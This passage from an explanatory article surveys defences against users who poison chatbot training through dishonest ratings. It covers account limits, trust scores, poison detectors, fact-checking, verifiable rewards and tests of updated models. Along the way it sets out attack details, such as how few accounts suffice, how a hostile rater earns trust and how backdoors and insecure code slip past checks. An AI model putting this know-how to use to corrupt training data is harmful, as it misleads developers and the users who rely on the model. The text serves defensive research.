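Removing both suspicious users and suspicious labels worked well against people who were usually wrong. It did worse than ordinary training when the trolls concentrated on messages that were hard to recognise as unsafe, and none of the other methods the researchers tried beat ordinary training either. They suggest this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind, so the filter had nothing to compare the trolls' labels with. Someone who gives false ratings only on an obscure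 subject presents the same problem.

The researchers also tested a milder version of the user-based approach on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. Taking the sender's other messages into account improved the detection of poor messages. This is useful evidence from a real deployment, but the researchers were trying to detect poor messages rather than dishonest ratings.

### Account limits and trust scores

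The simplest defence is to limit how much of each account's feedback enters training. If the developer counts at most five ratings per account each month, an attacker who wants 200 counted in a month needs 40 accounts. This would stop a lone troll but not a determined company. Sun and colleagues estimate that about ten accounts could poison a code assistant with 100,000 users who share their data, if each account gives as much feedback as a normal user. They note that accounts on free services cost almost nothing, and that an attacker could resell paid ones afterwards.

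A developer could instead limit the total influence of feedback on any one narrow subject, however many accounts it comes from. That would make extra accounts less useful to an attacker, but it would also hold back honest corrections. If a tenancy law changes, thousands of users may suddenly make the same valid complaint about an outdated answer.

Trust scores give some people's feedback more weight than others'. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proposes learning a score for each rater alongside the reward model. The score becomes positive if the rater tends to agree with the reward model, close to zero if the ratings look random, and negative if the rater consistently disagrees. A negative score reverses the ratings, so even ratings from someone who always prefers the worse answer become useful.

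The method assumes that reliable raters outnumber hostile ones. It also gives each person a single score, so a hostile user can easily earn trust by rating honestly most of the time. Suppose an account gives 95 honest ratings and five malicious ones. It agrees with honest opinion 95% of the time, which may be more often than a careless but honest user does, so its malicious ratings get extra weight.

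*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why better scores can't fully solve this. Hostile raters may be a small minority overall but a majority on one subject, as in the example with 200 malicious ratings and 50 honest ones. The paper proves that in such cases no method can recover the truth from the feedback alone. The developer needs outside information, such as an expert's check of some answers, and the paper shows that such audits are enough in its model.

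### Looking for suspicious examples

A developer can also search the training data for examples that look unusual. Sun and colleagues tried three detectors on their poisoned code. For the outdated encryption, one flagged 44% of the poisoned examples but also 45% of the clean ones, so it did no better than chance. Another removed about half of the inserted text but also removed 46% of the clean data. The third kept most of the clean data but missed nearly all of the poisoned examples.

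More recent tests used models that work with images. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports that the best of several detectors caught 6.4% of poisoned preference pairs while flagging 1% of clean ones. If a log had a million ratings and 200 were malicious, a detector with those rates would flag about 10,000 honest ratings and 13 malicious ones. *DPOison-VL* (2026) finds that its strongest filter performed close to random selection. In both studies, the attacker altered images to make the poison hard to see. Someone rating a chatbot's text can't hide poison that way, so these detection rates may not apply to chat.

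Malicious feedback from an ordinary user may be easier to detect because the attacker has to get the model to make the false statement, and the conversation records how. In the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, the prompts largely dictated the answers. A developer could discard ratings when most of the answer already appears in the request. This filter would probably have removed many of the false facts, but it would work less well for the insecure code, where the attacker specified only a small detail. It would also discard honest feedback from people who ask a chatbot to proofread a paragraph, since a good answer repeats most of what they wrote. Hillel and colleagues didn't test such a filter.

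Another approach is to make the training algorithm tolerate bad labels, as *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) aims to do. *The Alignment Illusion* warns that most robust methods were designed for random mistakes. An attacker's ratings all push in the same direction, so they don't cancel out as random mistakes partly do.

### Checking what the feedback rewards

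Before a model trains on a praised answer, software could check the answer's claims against reliable sources, without needing to identify the attacker. It should catch a false report that a central bank raised interest rates, but it would struggle with a claim about a little-known company that no reliable source discusses. For code, a security scanner can recognise common weaknesses, including the missing check that Hillel and colleagues used. Neither method helps if the attacker wants the model to prefer one brand or criticise a politician, because such an answer may contain no false statement.

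A checker that searches the web can also find material the attacker has planted there. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that moderators of Reddit forums on dietary supplements have already seen people try to influence AI research tools with planted posts. The tools read these posts when they search, so this attack differs from feedback poisoning, but the same posts could mislead a fact checker.

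Developers can do without users' judgments where a program can verify the answer, for example by running code against tests. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that GRPO with rewards from such a program uses no outside preference labels, so an attacker has none to corrupt. This is the most complete defence, but it covers only what the program checks, and insecure code can pass every test of whether it works.

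### Testing the new model

General tests can easily miss poisoning, as the nearly unchanged TinyMMLU scores show. *SAFER* (2025) reversed between 0.5% and 5% of the labels used to train a reward model. Reversing carefully chosen labels made the model much worse at judging safety, with little loss in its scores on ordinary chat. Reversing labels at random did little damage. An ordinary user couldn't select labels this precisely, but the result shows that a good chat score doesn't guarantee safety.

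*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) proposes a more specific check. The developer records how the released model refuses harmful requests, then measures whether each candidate update makes those refusals less likely. This could detect poisoning that weakens refusals but not poisoning that adds a false headline.

The developer can find a false headline only by asking the model about it. A more practical test would start by listing the subjects on which ratings had recently increased or changed direction. The old and new models would then answer plain questions about each subject many times, and reviewers would check the claims that had become more common. An insecure pattern in 60% of answers would be obvious in this test, but a backdoor would not, because the developer wouldn't know which trigger to include.

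None of the defences tested in these studies has been shown to stop an ordinary user from poisoning a commercial chatbot, and the studies report no confirmed case of such poisoning. However, Ju and colleagues cite Microsoft's Tay, an early chatbot that some users deliberately tried to teach bad behaviour. A successful attack might be hard to recognise. Zephyr-7B already picked the false financial news 34% of the time before any poisoning, so a false answer alone wouldn't reveal an attack. The company would have to trace the answer back to the ratings that encouraged it, which outsiders cannot do.
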